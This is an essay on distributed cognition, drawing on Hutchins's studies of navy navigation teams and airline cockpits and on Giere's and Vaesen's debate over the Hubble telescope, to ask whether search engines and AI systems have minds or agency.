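# Distributed Cognition in Systems of People and Machines, and Whether Search Engines and Algorithms Have Minds

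## What is being asked about minds, systems and agents

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that treats a group of people and their instruments as one system that can remember, calculate and decide. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed it in the 1990s, largely from watching a navigation team on a navy ship. The approach can now also be applied to search engines and AI assistants. An opposing view is that such machines have no minds because they only pass on what people wrote.

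An ordinary web search raises both ideas. Someone types "Can I freeze cooked rice?" and a short, correct answer appears. WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* described how Google has rebuilt its engine to answer such questions itself instead of returning a list of links. The person then asks what, if anything, did the thinking. It may have been the cooks and food scientists who wrote the web pages, the program that picked out and joined their statements, the person who framed the question and judged the answer, or all of these together. Or perhaps nothing did any thinking at that moment, because people had done it all beforehand.

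### Terms

Cognitive work means processing information so as to remember, infer, recognise or decide, whatever does the processing. A queue in a shop does cognitive work because, as Hutchins (2013) points out in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, it records the order in which customers arrived. People standing in a line don't have to keep track of who came before whom, as they would in a loose crowd, because their positions hold that information. When a customer leaves, the record changes too. This works only because the customers see the line as a queue and know which end the service is at, but the ordering itself takes place in the space they share, outside any one customer's head.

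*Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) gives the general rule behind the example, that a process is cognitive because of how its elements work together, whether they are inside one brain or spread among several. Some philosophers use the word "cognitive" more narrowly. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, reports that Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accept that teams with instruments compute, but hold that cognition proper, as a matter of fact, occurs only in brains. Robert Rupert sees no explanatory gain in calling such teams cognitive systems. Part of this dispute is about a word, and the definition above adopts the wider use, but no definition can settle whether a particular system remembers or infers something that none of its parts does.

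Having a mind means having mental states of one's own, and these come in several kinds. A man queuing at a shop believes that it closes at six, understands the notice on the door and feels his feet ache. One can ask whether a machine has beliefs without asking whether it ever feels pain.

Agency is the capacity to act on goals and representations that are one's own. The same man exercises agency when he leaves the queue because he wants to catch a bus and thinks it is due. A chess program is a harder case because it represents the board and searches for moves that will beat its opponent, but programmers gave it that goal. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) describes the goal as artificial and derived. But people also get many of their goals from parents and employers, and accounts of agency differ on what makes a goal one's own.

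Dennett and Haugeland discuss aboutness, which philosophers call intentionality. The printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" has derived meaning, because it is about Napoleon only through people who have beliefs about him and use those words to communicate. On the traditional view, the beliefs have original meaning, which means they are about Napoleon without anyone having to interpret them.

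Derived meaning can change while the thing that carries it stays the same. Dennett and Haugeland imagine a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When it accepts a coin, it enters a state that its owners read as "genuine quarter". Someone then moves it to Panama, where quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition as a quarter. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, its new owners count the same state as correct when a balboa causes it and as a mistake when an American quarter does.

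Philosophers disagree about whether thoughts escape this dependence. Dennett and Haugeland think the most promising approach is to deny that even mental states have original meaning. Aizawa and Adams, in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), reply that Dennett's case against original meaning fails for thoughts. Any argument about machines that relies on the distinction between original and derived meaning therefore relies on a disputed claim.

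### Four questions

The puzzle about the typed question divides into four:

- Does the whole system do cognitive work that no part does alone?
- Is the whole an agent?
- Does the machine do more than pass on what people put in?
- Does the whole, or any part of it, understand or feel?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. The queue keeps a record that no customer keeps, but it has no desires and pursues no goals, so it does cognitive work without being an agent. An insurance company has a better claim to agency, since it forms plans and pursues them for decades while its directors come and go. Philosophers who accept that claim call it a group agent, meaning an organised group that forms and acts on attitudes not reducible to those of any one member. Even if the company is an agent, the sorting machine in its post room only passes letters on. A pocket calculator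 does more than that. It can multiply two eight-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before and give an answer nobody knew, but few people would conclude that it understands multiplication or feels anything.

We also cannot infer that a whole has a property because its parts have it. Everyone in a queue understands and feels, but it does not follow that the queue does.

Blomberg similarly separates three claims within Hutchins's own theory. The first is that a team and its instruments compute. The second is that a person's cognitive processes can include things outside the body, and someone could accept either of these claims without the other. The third is that the team as a whole has a form of agency, with memory and perception of its own. Blomberg finds all three in Hutchins and regards the claim about agency as the contentious one.

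### The relay argument

The case against machine minds that began with the search engine can be put in steps:

1. All the content of the machine's answers came from people.
2. The machine only selects that content and passes it on.
3. What only passes on other people's content has no mind of its own.
4. So the machine has no mind of its own.

Dennett and Haugeland described an early version of this case in 1987, before the web existed. They imagined a computerized encyclopedia whose index had been turned into a system for answering typed questions. A naive user might take it for a person. One line of thought is that it would still be a tool, because it would have no goals apart from the artificial one of answering correctly, and whatever meaning its answers had would come from the people who used it. Dennett and Haugeland called this persuasive but "not really an argument".

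Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, takes a related view of language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from large amounts of it. He prefers to call AI a collaboration of people rather than a new entity. TechCentral.ie reports that he compares a language model to Wikipedia because both are vast documents made from many people's work, although the model's contributors are less willing and much less visible.

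Comparing a machine's answers with their sources tests two factual premises: that the content came from people, and that the machine only selects it and passes it on. A German court did something close to this in 2026, after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, tied two Munich publishers to scams. Boyd (2026) recounts in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* that Google argued its AI merely conveys what other people have written. In most jurisdictions, search engines have partial protection from liability because they point to outside websites, according to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*.

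The Regional Court of Munich refused to extend that protection to the summaries. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the reason was that the program had confused the publishers with other companies that really were dubious, and none of the linked sources made the connection. The ruling is preliminary, and The Indian Express' *Why a new court ruling against Google’s AI Overviews* dates it to 28 May 2026. Google maintains that the summaries "reflect" what is on the web.

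The court had to decide who is responsible for a false statement, and it could do so without asking whether anything has a mind. But its finding shows an ambiguity in the relay argument. People may have supplied every part of the false answer, though none of them made the accusation. Whether "all the content came from people" is true therefore depends on whether "content" means the parts or the finished claim.

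Still, the error is poor evidence of a mind, because a crossed telephone line can join parts of two conversations into a sentence that neither speaker said. If the factual premises are false, the relay argument fails, and whether the machine has a mind remains an open question.

There is also reason not to take a company's word for the factual premises. Boyd notes that technology firms assert the relay claim or its opposite, depending on which helps their defence. Character Technologies, sued over a teenager's suicide, claimed free-speech protection for its chatbot's output. Firms in copyright disputes have argued that training a model on books is "transformative" and resembles the way people learn and then produce something new.

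The premise that anything that only passes on other people's content has no mind is philosophical, and comparing texts could not establish it. Its main support is the distinction between original and derived meaning. Books contain meaningful sentences but have no minds. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* gives the natural explanation that the sentences get their meaning from the minds of the author and the readers. A machine that only forwards such sentences seems to be in the same position as the book.

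But a parrot's words also come from people, and the parrot presumably feels hunger, even though its words don't show it. One could defend the premise by reading "only" strictly, so that it applies to things that pass on content and have no mental life. But then anyone who says that a machine *only* passes on content is already assuming that it has no mental life. The parrot example does support the weaker claim that when a thing merely repeats what people have said, the good sense of the words is no evidence that it understands them.

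### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

Ada Lovelace made a precursor of the relay argument in 1843, in her published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed to take its instructions from punched cards. In the last note she warned against exaggerating the Engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She added that it could follow a mathematical analysis but had no power to anticipate truths.

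Lovelace thought people had to know the procedure the Engine would follow, but did not need to know the results already. In another note she observed that the Engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, so long as people knew the series of operations. Her example was the Moon's motion. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for its irregularities, but their figures differed in sign for fourteen and agreed exactly for only 101. She expected the Engine to eliminate the calculation errors behind such disagreements. It would then supply numbers that nobody yet had, though on her view it would still originate nothing.

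The best-known reply to Lovelace is in Turing (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing's paper on whether machines can think. Turing granted that Lovelace had no evidence of a machine that could think for itself, but argued that this did not show the Engine lacked the capacity. The Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital machine could originate ideas, the Engine could imitate it, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program.

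Turing then considered two looser versions of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated in a hurry and took risks. He expected critics to attribute the surprise to a creative act in his own mind, and answered that being surprised by a person or a book requires just as much of a creative act.

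He traced the objection to the mistaken assumption that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. If that were so, working out the consequences would add nothing.

The reply about surprise is weaker, since dice surprise people too. The reply about teaching bears directly on the relay argument. People get most of what they know from other people, so if getting content from people ruled out having a mind, most people would not have one. A defender of the relay argument has to name something that a pupil does with what she has learned and the machine does not. One candidate is drawing conclusions that her teachers never drew, which researchers can look for in a machine.

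Turing did not claim to have proved that machines can do this, and he described passages like the following comparison as "recitations tending to produce belief". He compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. In a small pile the disturbance from one incoming neutron dies away, and in a large enough one it grows. He thought most minds were like the small pile, but that in a few a single idea sets off a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be made to do the same. His practical suggestion was to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it.

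### Distributed cognition and the extended mind

Lovelace and Turing asked about the machine by itself. Two easily confused theories consider people and things together. The extended mind is the view that a person's mind can include things outside the body, such as the notebook in Andy Clark and David Chalmers's example. Distributed cognition is the view that a system of people and artifacts can do cognitive work and is therefore the right unit to study.

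Hutchins identifies two differences between the extended mind and distributed cognition. First, the extended mind is a kind of cognition. Some thinking crosses the boundary of the body and some does not, and evidence can help show which. Distributed cognition is a way of looking at all cognition, including what happens inside a single brain, and Hutchins accepts that no experiment could prove or disprove it. Second, the extended mind has a centre, the organism whose mind extends. Clark treats the biological brain as the core of individual human thinking, which Hutchins discusses in *Enculturating the Supersized Mind*. Distributed cognition does not assume a centre, so an investigator looks at where information flows most densely and may find one centre, several or none.

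The extended mind thesis concerns whether the search engine has become part of the mind of the person who asked about the rice, while distributed cognition concerns what she, the engine and the writers of the web pages do together. On the second view, they can remember something jointly without anybody's mind growing larger. No experiment can test this perspective as such, so the case for it has to come from particular systems in which an observer can follow a piece of information from one person or instrument to the next.

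## A navy ship's navigation team

In November 1980 Edwin Hutchins was aboard a US Navy ship as it came in from the Pacific to Seattle. He was there to study the sailors who ran the steam engines, but he went up to the bridge for the last few hours and the navigation team caught his attention. In 1984, while working for a Navy research laboratory, he went back to sea to study such a team. Hutchins recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that he set out to learn how individuals think in their ordinary surroundings, and that he realised how much it mattered that the thinking was spread across a group only after his first study period at sea.

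Navigation suited this kind of study because much of the information passes aloud or on paper, where an observer can record it. Hutchins transcribed the team's conversations from audio recordings and gave the ship and its crew false names. The account depends on what one observer chose to follow, but in a forum thread about a shorter version, *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a reader wrote that it clearly explained what he had seen on Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987. He added that a second team plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time, as a comparison and a backup.

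For most of a voyage, one person does the navigation. Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that when a ship enters or leaves port, the calculations can become more than any one person can manage. A team of about five then takes over and works out the ship's position every few minutes.

### One position fix

Suppose that a lighthouse lies at 71 degrees from the ship, measured clockwise from true north, which is somewhat north of east. That direction reaches the chart in five steps:

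1. A bearing taker looks at the lighthouse through an alidade, a telescopic sight, and turns it until a hairline crosses the lighthouse. The hairline also crosses a scale of degrees, which the gyrocompass keeps lined up with true north. The place where the hairline meets the scale now holds the information.
2. The bearing taker reads "zero seven one" and speaks it into a telephone circuit. For a moment the sound holds the information, and then only the memories of the people who heard it do.
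3. The bearing timer-recorder writes 071 in the bearing log, where anyone at the chart table can look it up later.
4. The plotter, who stands beside the recorder, sets a protractor-like tool called a hoey to 71 degrees. The angle of the tool now holds the information.
5. The plotter lays the hoey on the chart and draws a pencil line through the printed lighthouse. The ship must be somewhere on that line.

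This is called a line of position. Lines from two landmarks cross at the ship's position. The team always uses three lines, which form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point because no measurement is perfect.

In a passage that Blomberg quotes, Hutchins describes each step as trivial for the person who does it, and says that when done in the right order, "these trivial transformations constitute the computation of the ship's position".

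The people in the chain also interpret the same number differently. Seifert and Hutchins observed that a bearing taker may treat it as three digits read off a scale, without thinking of a direction. A bearing taker can therefore do the job well without knowing where the ship is. The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction and combine it with two others, but can find the ship this way without looking at the lighthouse.

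### How the team catches mistakes

Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error in the teams they watched. Team members caught and corrected virtually all the mistakes themselves, so there was little sign of them in the finished fixes.

The third line of position helps the team catch errors. If a bearing taker swaps two digits and reports 017 instead of 071, the line on the chart will be 54 degrees out and the triangle formed by the three lines will grow. The plotter knows there is an error, though the triangle by itself does not show which line is wrong.

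The bearing taker was better placed to catch this mistake, having just looked east and reported a number that means nearly north. But Seifert and Hutchins say that bearing takers often act as "meter readers" and let such errors through. They suggest replacing the partial display of directions at the sight with a full circle, to remind the bearing taker what the number means.

The order in which sailors learn the jobs also helps the team catch errors. Novices begin by gathering readings and move on to processing them, so a person who receives a number has usually done the job that produced it. A plotter who sees a bad line has some idea of how a bearing can go wrong. Apparently nobody chose this order to catch errors. If the Navy trained plotters ashore and sent them straight to the chart table, each might plot just as well, but the team would probably miss more mistakes.

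Correcting a mistake can also require one person to work out what another was thinking. Seifert and Hutchins describe a novice who had to say how far west a ship, already west of the harbour at noon, could go and still be back by four o'clock. The novice marked off four hours' travel from the harbour entrance, without allowing for the return trip. A more experienced sailor saw the mark and objected that the ship would not keep heading west until it got there. The right method is to start with the four hours available, subtract the time needed to get home from the present position, and halve what remains. A ship one hour out could go west for another hour and a half, leaving two and a half hours to return.

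The experienced sailor recognised the novice's mistake as a sensible answer to a different question. To do so, the sailor had to understand both the problem and the novice, and this understanding happened in one person's head. The team's ability to correct itself therefore comes partly from how it is arranged and partly from its members' understanding of one another.

### The gyrocompass failure

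On one voyage the ship lost its gyrocompass while entering a harbour. The bearing takers could no longer read true directions from their sights. They could only measure a relative bearing, which is the angle between the ship's bow and the landmark. To get a line of position, the team now had to do a sum for each landmark:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

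The compass heading is the direction of the bow according to the magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation corrects for the local difference between magnetic north and true north. If the compass heading is 15 degrees, the deviation 2, the variation 14 and the relative bearing 40, the true bearing is 71 degrees.

The terms give the same answer in any order, but some orders take more work. The first three terms add up to 31 degrees, which is the ship's true heading. While the ship stays on course, that figure is the same for every landmark. If the next landmark has a relative bearing of 95 degrees, a person who has kept the 31 needs only one addition to get 126. Working out three bearings from scratch takes nine additions, but keeping the subtotal cuts this to five.

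Nobody on the bridge saw this at the start. Four terms can be added in 24 orders, and UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, a course guide to the book, records that the team tried 13. A pocket calculator changed how the team did the task but did not make it faster or more accurate. The team computed more than thirty lines of position before it consistently added the first three terms together and kept the result. They later called this subtotal "total". The new method also gave them a natural place to divide the work, because one person can find the ship's heading while another adds the relative bearings.

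The result looked like the work of a good designer. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, accepts that the crew thought out some parts of their response, but argues that the division of labour arose without reflection, as each person adapted to their immediate task. In his view, the organisation itself discovered the solution before any of its members did, though they may have understood it afterwards. According to UC San Diego, no representation of the team's overall activity guided the changes.

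Someone who has just added three numbers for one landmark may notice that the numbers are the same for the next and reuse the sum. A colleague may then find that the caller wants only a relative bearing and start supplying that first. Each is making their own job easier, and after enough of these small changes the whole team has a new method.

Hutchins's evidence shows that the arrangement of a team can improve without a plan, but it does not show that the organisation "discovered" the improvement. People who cut across a lawn to save time will wear a path, and it may be the one a landscape architect would have chosen. The path is a good solution that nobody planned, but we would not normally say that the lawn or the crowd discovered it. To show that the team found its solution in the way a navigator finds one, Hutchins would need to identify something in the team that played the same role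 as the navigator's understanding of the problem.

### What the team can do that its members cannot

Hutchins, of UC San Diego, claims that groups must have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from the properties of the individuals alone, because so much depends on how the group is organised. Chapter 4 of his *Cognition in the Wild* compares this with physical work, where people acting together can do things that none of them could do alone.

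The claim needs care here, because one person does the same kind of navigation alone for most of a voyage. But one person working alone cannot repeat it every few minutes in a narrow channel and have someone else check each figure. The team is therefore distinctive in its speed and reliability, and navigation teams provide good evidence for both. The same five people could become slower or less reliable if they sat where they could not overhear one another.

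Hutchins also tested the idea by simulating communities of connectionist networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units, and varying how they communicated. More communication did not always make a group perform better. The same might be true of people. If everyone announces a first impression immediately, they may all settle on the same wrong answer. Looking separately first can let them correct one another later. The simulation shows that a group's performance can change with its pattern of communication, though it cannot show how a real bridge crew behaves.

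Tools also contribute. One is the rule that a ship's speed in knots is the number of yards it travels in three minutes, divided by 100. A ship that covers 1,200 yards in that time is making about 12 knots. The rule works because a nautical mile is a little over 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, but a sailor can use it without knowing either fact. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, quotes him arguing that such tools replace a hard task with an easier one that has the same answer, rather than amplifying anyone's abilities.

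All this supports the view that the whole does cognitive work that no part does alone. But the members, their tools and their arrangement may still fully explain a property that nobody could predict from each member alone. Two people can carry a piano that neither could lift, and their combined strength comes entirely from their muscles and the way they hold the piano.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

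Hutchins extended the argument to airliners after observing more than 100 flights from the cockpit. His paper *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* follows the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 as they prepare to land. An airliner's wing is shaped for fast flight, so as the plane slows, the crew have to extend panels called slats and flaps to keep it in the air. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the plane's weight, and getting the speeds wrong can cause a fatal accident.

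About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from an instrument and opens a booklet to the matching card. For 122,000 pounds, the card lists speeds from 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, to 177 with the slats out, down to a landing speed of 128 with the flaps fully extended. The pilot places the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot then marks the speeds by sliding small pointers, known as speed bugs, around the edge of an airspeed dial. Later, as the needle nears a bug, the pilot flying calls for the next setting and the other pilot moves the lever.

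At that point the pilots only have to see whether a needle is close to a marker, without recalling the number 227. Hutchins objects to calling the bugs a memory aid, because the pilots' own memories have not improved. He says the bugs are part of the process by which the cockpit remembers.

Pilots also use one marker in a way its designers did not foresee. An orange bug marks the target speed, and its base is about ten knots wide. If the needle points to any part of the base, the plane is within five knots of the target, so the pilot can check the speed without subtracting. The designers chose that width to make the bug easy to find without hiding more than one large mark on the scale.

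Hutchins uses "memory" to mean that a system creates a representation, saves it and later uses it to organise what happens. On that definition the cockpit clearly remembers. But the definition doesn't require the one who remembers to know what the stored item means, as people usually expect of memory. The dial has no permanent marks showing which wing setting belongs to which range of speeds, and Hutchins writes that the pilots must supply those meanings as they look at it. A bug set at 227 therefore has only derived meaning, which it gets from the crews who use it.

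### From computing to having a mind

Hutchins describes the ship's team in mental as well as computational terms. According to Blomberg, he attributes to it memory, perception, error detection, self-reflection and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Hutchins argues that such words are more than metaphors when applied to a team.

Cognitive scientists had described individual thinking as the step-by-step handling of symbols. On the bridge, people really do pass symbols to one another and transform them, so Hutchins thinks the description is literally true of the team and only a metaphor for the brain. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, he accuses cognitive scientists of making a "fundamental category error" by crediting individuals, taken in isolation, with abilities that belong to people working with tools and with each other.

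Even if he is right about this history, it does not follow that the team has a mind. A critic could use the same point to argue that if a team can handle symbols in just the way cognitive scientists described and still have no mind, then handling symbols in that way is not enough for having one. We can't tell from the example alone whether teams have minds or the old description of minds left something out.

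Blomberg argues that the theory of distributed cognition tacitly depends on the claim that teams are agents. He accepts that the team computes, but asks why this should make it a subject for cognitive science, when social scientists already study organisations. If the team's computing is itself a cognitive process, the theory needs a reason to treat the whole team as one cognitive system. Hutchins looks for the boundaries of a system where the density of interaction drops sharply. This works well for a bearing taker and an alidade, because the eye, hand, hairline and scale interact closely and continuously. But the telephone circuit carries only a few digits at a time, so the method works badly for the whole team, where interaction is sparse in the middle of the supposed system.

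Andy Clark rejects this test and puts more weight on practice. With practice, a person's brain comes to rely on a tool being there, and sometimes the person stops noticing the tool and attends only to the task. Blomberg allows that team members might come to depend on one another in a similar way. But a defender of distributed cognition cannot appeal to what the team notices without claiming that the team has experiences, and the observations on the bridge give no reason to think it does.

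A more modest reason to study teams is that we need to know about them to understand individuals. Blomberg cites a London Underground control room, where the sociologists Christian Heath and Paul Luff watched two members of staff. Each paid some attention to the other and acted in ways that showed a colleague what was happening. Psychologists could learn a lot from this about attention and coordination. But on Robert Rupert's view, which Blomberg sets out, human thinking depends very heavily on things outside the body without including them, so the staff would be the only thinkers in the control room, however much they relied on it.

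Blomberg concludes that the theory, as an account of human cognition, needs the claim about agency, and he leaves open whether that claim is true. His conclusion does not affect designers who use the theory to decide what equipment a workplace needs, because they can follow the information from person to person without deciding what counts as an agent.

The ship's team has a rather weak claim to agency as this report defines it. Hollan and Hutchins, quoted by Blomberg, say that institutions can have goals that individuals do not. That may be true of the Navy, but the navigation team supplies position fixes to a conning officer, who decides where the ship should go. The team adapts its methods, but nothing in the study shows it adopting or giving up a goal of its own.

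Blomberg also reports Rupert's objection that a group would need mental representations to have mental states, and that the team's spoken digits, log entries and pencil lines do not seem to qualify. They are conventional signs, which sometimes prompt a mental representation in a member who sees or hears them. Rupert considers several well-known theories of what makes a representation mental and finds that such signs do not qualify under any of them. A related objection is that only the plotter, and perhaps one or two others, knows where the ship is, so the knowledge is never literally on the chart.

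Hutchins could reply that the objection covers only the meanings people give to the signs, not the signs' function in the system. Blomberg develops a similar reply, suggesting that a team might deserve to be called an agent if it computed with representations that did not function as representations for any of its members. What each member thought would then probably not be enough to explain what the team did.

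The evidence from the gyrocompass failure counts against such a representation, even though the team improved its method before anyone understood the improvement. If no representation of the whole activity guided the change, then neither the team nor its members had one. The numbers that the team did pass around meant something to the people who added them. This episode is the best evidence that the team can adapt without a plan, which also makes it poor evidence that the team had thoughts of its own. Some other system might meet Blomberg's condition, but Hutchins's account of the bridge does not provide an example.

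Blomberg mentions another possible reason people resist the idea of group minds, which is that living things continually rebuild their own parts and boundaries. He regards attempts to apply this idea to organisations as metaphorical. Seifert and Hutchins do say a working team must "reproduce itself", because experienced people leave and it has to train novices while it works. The team's resemblance to a living thing is limited, since the Navy recruits the novices and posts them.

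In *Socially distributed cognitive agency*, Kiverstein and Newsome (2012) offer a way to defend Hutchins without looking for a hidden thinker in the team. They use "cognitive agency" for the agency people exercise when they act on objects that carry information, as a plotter does with a chart. For Clark, what goes on in the individual's brain determines this agency, whereas for Hutchins those brain processes are part of larger networks of people who interact according to social and cultural practices.

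Kiverstein and Newsome trace the disagreement to two kinds of dependence. A wall depends causally on the bricklayer who built it and constitutively on the bricks it is made of. They read Clark as holding that brains depend on culture causally, and Hutchins as holding that they depend on it constitutively. If Hutchins is right, culture trains the plotter beforehand and is also part of what the plotter's thinking consists of. Kiverstein and Newsome add that this would connect the extended mind with the view that the content of a person's thoughts depends partly on the community, which philosophers often treat separately.

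Plotting a fix seems to depend on a practice in the stronger way. A pencil line on paper is a line of position only because there are charts, conventions for measuring angles and people who follow them. Someone who drew the same line by accident would not have plotted anything. This dependence is relevant to the plotter's agency, but it does not make the team a second agent. Similarly, a footballer can score a goal only because the game has rules and other players, but the footballer still scores it. One can accept that the plotter's action is thoroughly social and still hold, as the philosopher Ronald Giere does, that only people are agents in such a system.

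## The Hubble Space Telescope and the people who run it

Ronald Giere, the philosopher who held that only people are agents in systems like Hutchins's, mainly studied large scientific instruments. Giere (2006) treats the Hubble Space Telescope, in orbit since April 1990, as a prime example of a distributed cognitive system. Machines do most of the work between the arrival of the light and the finished picture, so the telescope is a useful case for asking whether a system that does cognitive work must also be an agent.

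### From light to a conclusion

Suppose an astronomer wants to know whether a faint smudge is a galaxy. Staff on the ground prepare the commands for the observation, and Hubble's onboard computers can store up to 24 hours of them. During the exposure, sensors follow guide stars to keep the telescope pointed at its target. An electronic detector turns the light into electric charge and then into numbers, one for each pixel.

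The telescope sends these numbers by radio to a relay satellite, which passes them to a ground station at White Sands in New Mexico. Computers then correct them for known faults in the detector. Particles from space also leave bright specks in the images. Software can remove these by comparing two exposures of the same patch of sky, because a star shows up in both and a speck in only one. The astronomer then looks at a picture, discusses it with colleagues and concludes that the smudge is a galaxy.

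Vaesen notes in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition* that each step changes the signal slightly and contributes to the final image. The same was true on the ship's bridge, but there a person was involved in almost every step.

People can still overrule the machinery. When Hubble was about to leave the space shuttle in 1990, one of its solar arrays would not open properly, and two astronauts put on spacesuits to go out and help. Charles Bolden, who was aboard, recalls in NASA's *Not Yet Imagined* (2020) that ground controllers then sent a command to bypass a software module that protected the arrays from excessive tension. The array opened. The controllers could weigh the risk of a torn array against the risk of a spacewalk, which the module could not do.

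### Giere's case for human agency

Giere wanted to replace the traditional view that Hubble supplies evidence and the astronomers do all the thinking. He defined a distributed cognitive system as a system of people and artifacts that produces cognitive results no person or group could produce without the instruments. Hubble and its astronomers easily meet this definition, since no group of astronomers could see the faintest galaxies it detects with the naked eye.

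Giere spent time in the 1980s at a cyclotron in Indiana, a machine that fires light particles at heavy atomic nuclei. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, he recalls taking care to photograph its instruments without the people who used them, which he later thought was a mistake. He also came to think that "Who is gathering the data?" was a badly framed question, because the accelerator, detectors, computers and staff gather the data together.

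If the system extends beyond people's skins, it needs a boundary. The cyclotron ran on electricity from coal, some of it mined as far away as Montana. Giere leaves the mines out because they only keep the machine running and don't affect which results it produces. If the laboratory sent its data to a computer in Montana for processing, that computer would be part of the system.

Giere's rule counts as part of the system anything that people designed to affect the specific quality of the output and that works as designed. He was inclined to count undesigned influences too, but that would include too much. For example, the galaxy affects Hubble's picture more than any part of the telescope does, but it is not part of the system that observes it.

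Giere called the whole system cognitive but did not think this gave it a mind. He thought that "mind" could keep its everyday use, for creatures with brains, while scientists used "cognition" more widely. He allowed that every existing cognitive system probably includes a person, but the mind in the system is then that person's.

One of his examples is a person who uses a desktop computer to multiply two ten-digit numbers much faster than they could alone. Vaesen reports that Giere thought it would defy common sense to say that the pair remembers the answer, forgets it or regrets forgetting it. That is less clear for remembering than for regret, since people happily say that a computer remembers a password, and Hutchins says that a cockpit remembers its speeds. Regret seems to require caring about the mistake, so the example is better evidence that the pair has no feelings than that it has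 no memory.

Giere, in *The Role of Computation in Scientific Cognition*, also compares instruments with a falling ball. If someone drops a ball from a height h, its height after t seconds is roughly

y = h − ½gt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A ball dropped from 20 metres is about 15 metres up after one second. We can calculate this, but the ball just falls. It has no symbols for its height and no rules for changing them, and it does not know where it is. Giere infers that the instruments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, do not know anything by themselves either.

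The comparison with a falling ball suits a mirror better than a computer, which does have symbols and rules. Giere (2003) recognises this difference in *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition*, describing Hubble as a hybrid of a physical system (the telescope), computers, and a human culture that includes the scientists who interpret the images. Even if none of the instruments knows anything, the whole system also includes people, so the comparison cannot show that the whole knows nothing.

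Giere's argument from interpretation is stronger. A row of numbers supports a claim about a galaxy only if someone has reason to trust the detector and the software, and only the scientists have such reasons. Patton (2019) similarly distinguishes epistemic agents from epistemic tools. An object is an epistemic tool for an agent if there is a procedure by which it can provide a source of knowledge that is acceptable under the agent's own method. Hubble's pictures therefore count as evidence by the astronomers' standards, even if the telescope has none.

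### Does an experiment know its own results?

Giere was answering writers who thought distributed cognition called for wider notions of knowledge, mind or even consciousness. He counted among them Clark, Hutchins, and the sociologists Karin Knorr-Cetina and Bruno Latour, who treats instruments as well as people as actors.

Knorr-Cetina studied experiments at CERN that ran for years and involved hundreds of people. No individual or small group could have produced the results, and she argued that the papers' long author lists reflect this. She concluded that the experiment itself had become the knower. She also wrote that the stories scientists told one another gave the experiment "a sort of consciousness".

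Giere replies that Knorr-Cetina assumes that knowledge always needs a special knower. Scientists can say "This experiment has shown that the particle exists" without crediting the knowledge to anyone, and individuals can then learn the result in the ordinary way. Knorr-Cetina describes collective consciousness as public talk that lets everyone see what needs doing. Such talk can keep hundreds of people informed without the experiment itself having any experience.

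The impersonal way of speaking creates a problem for Giere. He holds that a result becomes scientific knowledge only when it is made public, so the system that produces it has to include the whole scientific community and its journals. He admits that such a system has "very fuzzy boundaries", although he had told critics of the cyclotron example that cognitive systems were not too amorphous to manage.

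Giere thought that researchers would settle the choice between these descriptions, if they ever did, by finding out which one best served the study of science, and not as a simple matter of fact. By that standard, a historian of astronomy has good reason to do without a Hubble-wide agent. The historian can already explain who proposed an observation, what the detector recorded and why the astronomers believed it, and adding such an agent would explain nothing more. But a description's usefulness can't settle whether something feels; whether a dog is in pain, for example, doesn't depend on which description biologists find convenient.

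### Vaesen's criticism

Krist Vaesen argues that Giere cannot treat Hubble and its scientists as one cognitive system while allowing only the scientists to know things. He divides the production of knowledge into four jobs:

1. Capture the data.
2. Send them to Earth.
3. Put them into a form that people can use.
4. Turn them into knowledge.

In a truly distributed system, no single part does the job of the whole, just as no part of a watch keeps time by itself. But if only people can know things, only the scientist can do the fourth job, which Vaesen thinks is the same as the job of the whole. The other three jobs then belong to a separate system that supplies data. This is the picture Giere set out to replace, in which an instrument produces evidence and a person produces knowledge.

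Vaesen imagines that the machinery also does all the calculations and writes a brilliant report on the age of the universe. On Giere's assumptions, there is still no knowledge until a scientist approves the report, and the scientist's own reasons and judgement fully explain that approval.

A defender of Giere might say that the whole system produces the knowledge, though only people then have it. Vaesen answers that correct data become knowledge through interpretation and justification. If people supply these, then people, not the whole system, produce the knowledge.

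But the fourth job is only part of what the whole system does. The scientist starts with data, while Hubble and the scientist together start with light. Similarly, an oven turns dough into bread, but a bakery starts with flour. Giere can therefore say that only people know things and still describe one system that produces knowledge.

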